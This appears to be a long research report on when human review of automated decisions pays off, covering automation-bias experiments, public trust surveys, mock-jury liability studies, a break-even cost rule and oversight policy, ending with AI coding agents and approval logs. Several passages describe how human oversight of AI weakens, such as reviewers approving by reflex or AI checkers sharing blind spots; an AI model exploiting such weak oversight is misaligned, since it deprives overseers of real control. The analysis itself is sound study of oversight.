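Drivers can watch the road and still fail to respond to a hazard. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. The researchers had told them that the car could not handle every situation, and the car reminded them to keep their eyes on the road. After about half an hour, the car approached an obstacle that it would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking straight at it, so a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected a problem. Many of them had apparently come to expect the car to deal with it.

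Pilots can have a similar problem anticipating what the aircraft will do next. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly still good, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising failed instruments, both of which a supervisor must do before taking over.

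### Why practice may differ from the laboratory

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a machine. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 percent. Some radiologists still rejected half, while others accepted almost all of them.

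The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully, and agreement figures can't show which. Patient deaths did not change while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, so any harm was too small to show in the death figures, which are a crude measure of missed clots.

Rare disasters are even harder to study. If software makes a catastrophic mistake once in 100,000 cases, an experiment with 50 cases per person will almost never include one. Researchers therefore plant far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, as Dratsch and colleagues did with 12 in 40. People probably stay more alert when errors are that common, so the results may overstate how well human checkers perform. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who made a hundred small decisions worse but prevented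 one loss on the scale of Knight Capital's would look harmful in most of these studies.

Experiments also use a fixed set of cases, such as X-rays, so they can't measure deterrence. An applicant may be less willing to invent an income if a loan officer might phone the employer, and a programmer may test code more carefully if a colleague will read it. Both benefits can occur even if the checker never catches anything. Removing the check could therefore make the incoming cases worse.

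Accountability can also make a checker's decisions worse. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with sham AI results that were wrong in 12 cases. When the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists wrongly asked for a follow-up scan in 81 percent of readings if they had been told its result would be deleted, and in 86 percent if they thought it would stay on file. Without AI, the figure was 51 percent. A radiologist who overrules a recorded warning has more to explain if a cancer appears later, and so has a reason to defer to the AI even when it is wrong.

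### Designs that work better

Small changes in what people are told can improve their checks. In *The message matters*, automation bias was weaker when the computer's message said that a cancer was "likely" instead of "present". *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found a benefit from telling people reading the images that the computer can be wrong. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations.

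Showing the computer's marks only when people ask for them is more of a trade-off. In one experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who had to ask raised false alarms 17 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for those who always saw the marks. But they missed 32 percent of the cancers, compared with 26 percent.

A larger change is to have people check only some cases. In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would send most cases either to the program alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the program's help. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would need to see only about half the cases. MASAI used a milder version, in which software chose which mammograms got a second reader.

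Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a policy directly. They paid members of the American public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. In a first group of 1,501 people, participants were right 62 percent of the time when the AI put the chance that a statement was true near 50 percent, so they clearly improved on the AI's estimate. When that estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was most unsure.

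The researchers used those limits to design policies and tried them on about 2,000 new participants:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| A person without AI | 68.9% |
| A person who sees the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise a person without AI | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise a person who sees its estimate | 74.9% |

Having a person check every statement gave worse results than having no person check, and sending people only the uncertain statements gave the best results. Most of the benefit came from choosing who should decide each statement. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain ones added almost nothing, which matches the X-ray result.

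This design sends people the exceptions, so it works only if the software's confidence scores are reliable. The researchers used a large set of statements with known answers to convert the AI's raw scores into accurate probabilities. A bank entering a new market or a hospital with a new scanner may have no such set. The people who receive the exceptions may also change how they judge. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists who see a list with an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously shift their threshold for calling a scan suspicious.

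Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in the fact-checking task and people responded to its estimates as before. The share of statements worth sending to a person would fall from 45.5 percent to 13.9 percent. The model alone would be right 86.4 percent of the time, and the best mixture of model and people 86.7 percent. If a person who saw the model's estimate decided every case, accuracy would be 83.0 percent. The researchers also examined 20 statements on which the model disagreed with the official answer, and judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. The model is therefore probably more accurate than calculated here, and even fewer statements may need a person.

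## Surveys and mock trials: trust and blame

A business may keep a human check even if it worsens results, because customers insist on it or because the business fears that a court would punish it for not having one. People who predicted that humans would stay in the loop often gave one of these reasons. Researchers have tested the first mostly with surveys, and the second with mock trials, in which ordinary people read about an invented lawsuit and decide who should win.

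### Fear of riding without a driver

Since 2016, the American Automobile Association (AAA) has regularly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | Over 70% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
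| 2025 | About 60% |

In AAA's 2025 survey, 13 percent said they would trust a self-driving car (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). AAA questioned 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 points (Kelley Blue Book). In samples of that size, a change from 68 to 66 percent is too small to distinguish from chance, but the larger swings are probably real.

Those swings had little to do with what the cars could do. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017, then rose again within four months. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) linked the rise to recent accidents, including the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Hardly anyone outside the industry had ridden in a car with nobody at the wheel, so most respondents were reacting to the news. Fear jumped again in 2023 (Teslarati, 2024). Because survey answers can change this much in a few months,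 they are poor evidence of what the public will never accept.

The newest large American survey uses milder wording. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Seven percent were extremely or very comfortable, 16 percent somewhat comfortable, 28 percent not too comfortable and 43 percent not at all comfortable. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, 73 percent of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country in the study.

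Ignorance explains only part of Americans' distrust of self-driving cars. Pavlov (2026) reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that 58 percent of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43 percent two years earlier, but their confidence in it had not risen.

Even so, most Americans expect driverless cars to become common, though few want one themselves. In a Gallup poll from autumn 2025, 31 percent thought this would happen within five years, up from 19 percent in 2018, and another 34 percent expected it in six to ten years (Gizmodo). Only 19 percent wanted to own or lease a driverless car, the same share as in 2018 (Miami Herald).

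### What people do when the cars arrive

Few Americans have tried a driverless car, and survey estimates of the share vary. Pew found 5 percent, Batur and Pendyala found about 7 percent among 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, and Gallup found about 10 percent in autumn 2025. Growth in ridership can't explain the differences, because the earliest survey gave the highest figure. Wording may explain some of them. Pew asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and someone who had tried one once might answer no. Some respondents may also count a car that steers itself while its owner watches.

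The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, between February and May 2026. Only 5 percent had recently used a driverless taxi, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Many of the rest may not have needed a taxi or may live outside Waymo's service area, so the figure doesn't measure how many people refuse to use one.

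A taxi company can also do well even if most people don't use it. The 23 percent of adults who told Pew they would be at least somewhat comfortable are roughly 60 million people, far more than a fleet of a few thousand cars can carry. Waymo's ridership in California has kept growing despite public unease. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it.

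Trying the technology seems to make people more comfortable with it, though much of the evidence is weak. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that drivers whose cars had partly automated features trusted those features more than other drivers did. But people who trust such features are also more likely to buy them. Xu and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by measuring the same people twice. In *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?*, they gave 300 people a ride in an automated car and found that they trusted it more afterwards. People too frightened to get in don't take part in such an experiment, so it can't show whether a ride would increase their trust.

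### Aircraft, hospitals and banks

An airline would find it harder than a taxi company to rely on the minority of customers willing to travel without a human operator, because it has to fill a couple of hundred seats at a fixed time. When the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017, 54 percent said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17 percent said they were likely to. The survey predates the first public driverless taxi service. No airline has offered a pilotless flight, so nobody can compare the answers with what passengers do.

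People do not seem to fear all automation equally. In yearly surveys by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose, while comfort with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars fell. Driverless trains run on tracks and have carried passengers for decades.

In medicine, many people accept AI but want a person to check it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. About half or more would let AI analyse scans or lab tests if a person reviewed the result. The answers varied with the stakes. Twenty-six percent would let AI translate alone, but only 5 percent would let it decide insurance claims alone, and 46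 percent wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

These answers show a preference for human review when respondents give up nothing to get it, because Yam and colleagues did not ask people to choose between a doctor's reading next month and a program's reading today. Some Americans already consult software without a doctor. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that people use chatbots to help diagnose themselves, among other things, and that nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful. But these people chose to use a chatbot and can ignore its answer. A hospital patient usually can't choose how the hospital reads a scan, so patients' unease is more likely to affect radiology through regulators and legislators than through lost customers.

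Opinions and use also differ in lending. In a 2018 Pew survey of 4,594 American adults, 68 percent called it unacceptable for businesses to use automated scores, based on many kinds of consumer data, to help decide whom to offer loans and other deals. Yet people borrow through heavily automated marketplaces such as Upstart's. Applicants may care more about getting the money than about who approves it, or they may not know that software made the decision.

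### A radiologist on trial

Bernstein and colleagues, who also ran the sham-AI experiment with chest X-rays, published a mock-jury study in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist whom a patient's side was suing over a missed finding. One case concerned bleeding in the brain, and the other a chest abnormality whose late treatment led to death. In each case the radiologist had made the same mistake, but the researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, gives most of the results for the brain bleed:

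| What the jurors read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | About 56% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% |
| AI also found nothing, with its rate of missed cases | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| AI found the bleed, with its rate of false alarms | Just under 50% |

Overruling a correct alarm raised the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by nearly 20 percentage points compared with having no AI. Slightly fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when the AI also missed the bleed than when there was no AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The chest case followed a similar pattern, although telling jurors about false alarms made less difference.

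The two error rates were the share of scans the AI marked as clear that actually showed disease, and the share of its alarms that were false. Bernstein explains their effect by saying that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect" until somebody tells them otherwise. The second rate also gives the radiologist a direct defence, because if half of a program's alarms are false, a careful doctor has to overrule many of them and will sometimes be wrong.

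The percentages are not forecasts of real verdicts, because participants read a short summary, heard no rival experts and did not deliberate, and nobody would lose money or a career over their answers. The differences between groups are more trustworthy, because chance decided who read which version. They may also matter in the many malpractice cases that never reach a jury, since lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess what a jury would do.

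### Why it is safer to agree with an alarm

Suppose an AI flags a possible bleed on a scan, and the radiologist thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that it's real. Overruling the AI would usually spare the patient an unnecessary follow-up. But if the radiologist is wrong, the AI's warning makes a lawsuit harder to defend. Ordering the follow-up rarely leads to a lawsuit, even if it finds nothing. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the cost of a needless follow-up "is then passed on to the patient", who faces more tests and worry.

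This pressure mainly pushes radiologists toward reporting findings. When the program finds nothing, a radiologist who sees something suspicious can still report it at little legal risk. The legally safest course is therefore to report anything that either the radiologist or the program flags. That would catch more disease, but it would also produce more false alarms and lose much of the benefit of a human check.

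In March 2026 the same team published a second experiment, which tested whether radiologists would be blamed less if they read the scan twice. The 282 participants judged a version of the brain-bleed case in which the AI had flagged the scan. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if he or she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The share was 53 percent if the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand, without the AI. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 11 to 33 percentage points. Reading every scan twice would use up time that the software was supposed to save.

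The pull towards agreement is not peculiar to radiology or to American jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an American experiment from 2020, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors might have made the same decision. These are the averages for 1,202 Americans:

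| AI's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Non-standard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

The top row is weak evidence about AI, because a doctor who rejects the standard dose is also departing from normal practice. The bottom row is stronger evidence, because accepting the AI's advice there meant leaving standard care, yet participants rated that about as reasonable as staying with it. They seem to have excused the departure because the AI recommended it. The 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians also rated the two choices in the bottom row about equally reasonable. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judge appoints.

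These results count against the prediction that fear of lawsuits would stop doctors from following AI. They don't show how a court would treat an AI system that worked alone, because every case involved a doctor who could be blamed. For now, American malpractice law holds the physician responsible whether or not AI was involved, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). European radiologists were divided in a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, with 41 percent expecting the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system and another 41 percent favouring sharing it with the manufacturer.

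### After people see a machine make a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In several experiments, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. They chose whether their bonus would depend on a person's forecasts or the model's. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

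But people don't start out distrusting algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people usually gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two findings are compatible if people expect a machine to be nearly perfect and are disappointed when it isn't. That disappointment may not last in ordinary work. The radiologists who used the blood-clot software rejected fewer of its findings over time, even after judging many of them wrong.

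In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues found that participants were much more likely to use a model's forecasts if they could adjust them, even slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. People may therefore really want a human in the loop and still be satisfied with nominal review. A business could make customers or staff comfortable with a machine by offering an override that hardly affects the result.

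### Who gets the blame

People seem to judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same harm when each acts alone. Liu, Du and Xu (2019), in *Machines versus humans*, described identical crashes to participants, who considered them more serious if a self-driving car had caused them than if a human driver had.

The result changes when a person and a machine share control. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some versions the human drove and the car could step in, and in others the roles were reversed. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the human more, regardless of which had been driving. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards the makers of faulty automated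 cars.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the company that built the system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, is an example, although she had also neglected her job. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the mock-jury studies, told AJMC that software companies usually have little exposure in malpractice cases, "leaving individual practitioners in hospitals holding the bag".

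A company that sells such software can thus gain protection from blame by keeping a person in the loop, even if the person doesn't make the system safer. An operator of driverless taxis gives up that protection because there is no driver.

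## When a human check is worth its cost

An employer who keeps a person in the loop pays for that person's time and gets fewer errors, legal protection or both. A simple break-even rule measures the cost and benefits in the same units, which helps explain why a bank might drop a human check that a hospital keeps.

### The rule

Suppose the bank that received the roof loan application uses software to approve loans, and an officer checks each approval before the bank releases the money. A few approvals are mistakes, such as a loan to somebody who made up an income.

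| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Share of the software's decisions that are wrong | 1% or 0.1% |
| *d* | Share of those errors that the officer corrects | 0.5 |
| *L* | Loss from each error | $10,000 |
| *f* | Share of correct decisions that the officer wrongly overturns | 0.002 |
| *M* | Loss from each of those | $1,000 |
| *c* | Cost of one check, including delay | $20 |
| *s* | Legal or insurance cost saved because a person signed | $0 or $25 |

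The check pays for itself when

*e·d·L* − (1 − *e*)·*f·M* + *s* > *c*

If the software is wrong 1 percent of the time, the officer prevents an average loss of $50 per loan and causes a loss of about $2 by refusing good borrowers. The net benefit of about $48 exceeds the $20 cost of the officer's review, so the bank keeps the review. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, the officer catches only one bad loan in every 2,000 loans reviewed. The benefit falls to about $3, and the bank should drop the review. But if an insurer charges $25 less per loan when an officer signs, the benefit rises to about $28 and the bank keeps the review.

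These numbers are invented to show how the rule works. With no legal saving, the break-even error rate is about 0.44 percent. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, even an officer who caught every error would be worth only $8 a loan. With the $25 legal saving, the officer would be worth keeping even if the software never made a mistake, so the bank would have a business reason to keep a review in name only.

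To estimate *d* and *f*, an organisation has to record what its reviewers do. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes counting the errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change and the unclear cases they pass on. Counting accepted errors takes a second, independent audit, because the first reviewer didn't notice them.

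The error rate is also hard to know without checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is that low, somebody has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. By the same formula, the bank would need about 680 flawless loans in a row, and it would have to check them more carefully than its officer usually does, since the usual check misses half the errors.

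### Which cases to check, and what a check costs

An average error rate can hide a few risky cases. Suppose the software handles 1,000 loans with an average error rate of about 0.1 percent, but the chance of error is 3 percent for 20 of them and 0.04 percent for the other 980. Checking the 20 costs $400 and saves about $3,000. Checking the other 980 costs $19,600 and saves almost nothing, because the officer loses about as much by refusing good borrowers as is saved by catching bad ones. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a reviewer with time for a fixed number of cases should take those with the largest expected saving, and that each extra case then saves no more than the one before. This is the economic argument for exception handling, and it depends on the software estimating its own errors reliably.

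The cost of a check includes the reviewer's wages, and *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of delaying other work while the reviewer reads a draft. A case may therefore be worth checking when the queue is short but not when it is long.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms the economic case for AI depends on how much cheaper it is to check an output than to produce it. Comparing a figure with the form it came from is quick, but checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it. For example, a radiologist has to read the whole scan to confirm that it is clear.

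The cost of using machines is also falling faster than the cost of people's time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the result as a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify. A second AI system could check the work for less, but according to the paper, the two systems may share blind spots. Using a checker with the same blind spots would lower both *c* and *d* in the break-even rule.

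### Why a better machine can make the check weaker

The example kept *d* at 0.5 while the software improved. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave several reasons why *d* might fall. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over if something went wrong.

The first reason was limited attention, since experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

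Skill also fades without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few smooth steps, but after a long time only watching, the same person may overshoot and make it oscillate. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, and conditions are probably already abnormal.

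Bainbridge's most general point is that an employer who installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions, has set "an impossible task". The operator can judge only whether a result looks acceptable. This also applies to a reviewer who checks every decision, and it is a bigger problem for a loan officer looking at a score built from hundreds of variables than for a radiologist, who can read the scan independently.

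Her remedies included simulators and a short period of manual control in each shift. Both cost money, and she concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. So as *e* falls, *c* may have to rise just to keep *d* the same.

In Lijo's model, *d* can fall even if the reviewer behaves sensibly. A reviewer who knows the error rate and weighs the time spent checking against the losses from missed errors will check less as the machine improves. With Lijo's numbers, that reviewer catches about 92 percent of errors when a tenth of drafts are wrong, 58 percent when 2 percent are wrong and 15 percent when 1 percent are wrong. The share of finished work containing an error stays at about 0.85 percent throughout, so the better machine saves time without improving quality. In a small experiment, Lijo also told an AI reviewer that drafts were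 wrong a tenth as often as they were. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment tested only one AI model and is not direct evidence about people.

According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Bastani and Cachon showed in 2025 that more reliable AI can make it harder to give people an incentive to stay alert. One plausible reason is that when errors are rare, a manager can't easily tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

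Errors may also become harder to see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and a better model can supply both even when it is wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests can wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, long before any failure reveals the problem.

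If *d* fell to 0.25 as the bank's error rate fell to 0.1 percent, the benefit of the check would be 50 cents instead of $3. But *d* does not have to fall. The errors that remain in a good system may be strange enough for a person to spot easily, and in some of the experiments described earlier, changing how the software presented its advice improved people's checks.

Bainbridge predicted that there would "always be a substantial human involvement with automated systems". She argued that automating some tasks costs more than it is worth, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. In a law review article that draws on Bainbridge's ironies, Meg Leta Jones wrote that "humans will always be in the loop". Both predictions are safe if designing, maintaining and supervising machines counts as involvement. If Jones meant that a person approves each decision, share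 trading had already disproved her claim.

### Who bears the loss

An organisation that applies the rule will normally count only its own losses. Suppose the bank sells its loans to investors and bears only $2,000 of each $10,000 loss. With a 1 percent error rate, the check now saves the bank about $8 per loan, which is less than the officer costs, so the bank drops it. The check would have saved the bank and the investors together $28 per loan after paying the officer.

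The people Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused of fraud bore most of the losses from its errors. Its fraud-detection system, MIDAS, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, charged people with fraud if they didn't answer, and took money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93 percent of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The two figures don't give a clean measure of *d*, because the reviewed cases may have differed to begin with. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

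The law affects *s*, often by accident. Crootof and colleagues cite the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some software that advises health professionals from needing FDA approval if the professional can review the basis for its advice. The Duke University team that built Sepsis Watch, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, worked with regulatory officials to make sure it qualified. The act requires only that the designer intend such a review, so a company can get the exemption even if doctors rarely do one. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so it isn't the reason radiologists still read scans.

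A human check can also increase legal risk. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept people away from much of the material it collected, on the theory that a machine's processing is not a "search" under the Constitution. In medicine, three scholars cited by Crootof and colleagues warn that software could become so accurate that following it is the legal standard of care. A doctor who overruled it would then add to the legal risk, and the mock juries already lean that way.

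### Who takes the blame

Part of *s* may be a cost the company has moved to the person who signs. Elish (2019) illustrates this in *Moral Crumple Zones* with Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

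The pilots made a basic error, but the design made it harder to correct. The two control sticks were not linked, so one pilot could push forward without feeling that the other was pulling back. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American headlines concentrated on the pilots, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

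Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so under that standard only the pilot can be at fault when the handover goes wrong. She says automation has nonetheless made flying much safer. Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of investigation had pointed to the software. Elish expects operators to be blamed mainly when an accident is sudden and highly publicised, as in the Tempe crash.

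The law review article *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the person in the loop to the people outside it who make the design choices. A reviewer's signature would then shield the company from less liability, so the company would have less reason to keep a reviewer who catches almost no errors.

### Rules that require a person

A government worried about a faulty system can require a person to oversee it. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

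One of his cases is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court reasoned that a judge is "free to rely on portions of the assessment while rejecting other portions". This protects a defendant only if judges can tell which portions are wrong.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In effect, the agency would have to measure *d* before relying on it. The first flaw Green identifies doesn't apply to some tasks, since the suppliers who could adjust a credit score did reduce late payments, but his evidence requirement would allow such checks. His claim that oversight rules legitimise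 bad systems is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected without those rules.

### What a reviewer does besides catch errors

Defenders of human review can reply that the break-even rule leaves out many of the reasons to have a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes, only one of which is correcting errors. A person can also give reasons for a decision, show respect for the individual it affects, slow a system down, or stop it in an emergency. Some of these purposes are unrelated to accuracy, and a legislature may reasonably want human review for them even if it makes decisions slower or slightly worse.

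The rule also treats each error as a separate event, although one software fault can affect thousands of cases. Suppose the bank's software makes 1,000 loans a day and a bad update makes 5 percent of them wrong. If each wrong loan costs $10,000, the fault costs $500,000 a day. An officer who checks 20 random loans a day and misses half the errors would find at least one on about two days in five, compared with one day in a hundred at the normal error rate of 0.1 percent, so the change would soon be obvious. If the officer recognises the fault within a week, and complaints would have taken a month to reveal it, the checks save about $11.5 million. They cost $146,000 a year, so they would be worthwhile even if such a fault happened only once in 75 years.

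This is a strong argument for having people look at some cases, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each loan in advance. The officer can check the sample after the money has gone out, and it also provides evidence about *e*. The officer also needs the authority and means to stop the software, which Knight Capital's staff failed to do in time.

Protecting rights doesn't always require a human to approve a decision in advance. European law now lets applicants who are refused a loan get an explanation or a second opinion. But a review afterward is too late if the decision can't be undone, as when a weapon fires.

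### The five fields compared

| Field | Time for a check | Cost of a check | Loss from one error | Who bears most of it | Who must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Far less than a second | More than it is usually worth | Usually small, unless it repeats | The trading firm | Nobody has to justify removing the person, but brokers must run automatic limits |
| Aviation | Seconds to hours | A few dollars a passenger | Up to hundreds of lives | Passengers and crew | Whoever wants fewer pilots |
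| Radiology | Usually minutes to days | Seconds to minutes of a doctor's time | One patient's health or life | The patient | The maker of autonomous software |
| Credit | Minutes to days | Similar for small and large loans | Up to the whole loan | The lender, or the applicant after a wrong refusal | Mostly nobody in advance |
| Driving | Seconds or less | A driver's wages | Usually one or a few lives | The people in the crash | Varies by country and state |

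In trading, delay alone costs too much for a human check to be worthwhile. Crootof and colleagues point out that regulators could have required a signature on every trade, so not requiring one was also a choice. For small loans, the lender's own calculation of whether a check is worthwhile is a fair guide, except that it leaves out most of the harm from wrong refusals.

An airline crash is so costly that even a very small reduction in risk can justify a second pilot. Suppose a crash kills 300 people and society values each life at $10 million. At $2,400 a flight, a second pilot is worth the money if he or she prevents more than one crash in 1.25 million flights. Nobody has the data to tell whether second pilots do, so the decision depends on whether their supporters or their opponents have to prove their case.

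Insurance and payment rules make *s* large in American radiology, while it is small for driverless taxi companies, which answer for their crashes anyway.

Five cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because many of them occur together. In trading and credit, an error rarely kills anyone, the firm bears much of the loss, results arrive quickly, and no regulator demanded proof before firms removed the person. Any of these could explain why machines took over early in those fields, and aviation differs on all four. Driving shows that danger to life alone isn't enough to keep a person in place, but driving also differs from aviation in how many people one crash can kill, the wages saved per passenger and how easily a company can start small.

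It is also unclear whether laws that require a person keep people in these jobs, or whether legislators keep the laws only because the machines aren't good enough yet. Pilots, radiologists and floor traders all resisted being replaced, but only the floor traders lost most of their old work, so resistance alone can't explain the difference.

Comparisons within a field are more informative. Driverless trucks ran on public roads in Texas while California still banned them, so the law can matter even when the technology is the same. Some banks let software approve small loans but have officers decide on large ones, under the same laws and in the same year. This suggests that the size of the possible loss matters, but large loans are also harder to score, so a higher error rate could explain the difference too.

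## AI agents: what usage records show about human approval

An AI agent that writes software may edit dozens of files and run hundreds of commands to finish one task. The companies that sell these agents log the actions, so they can count how often users approved an action before it took effect. These counts can be compared with a decade of claims that AI will need, or will always have, a human in the loop.

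### Predictions from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Tse and Esposito wrote in *Robots might not take your job* that AI "cannot function without humans in the loop". Their examples included people who rate videos and test new services for Google. They recommended letting machines work up to 95 percent accuracy and having engineers handle the rest. This arrangement belongs on the exception-handling rung of the ladder of control. Both were business school professors who also held posts at a technology company.

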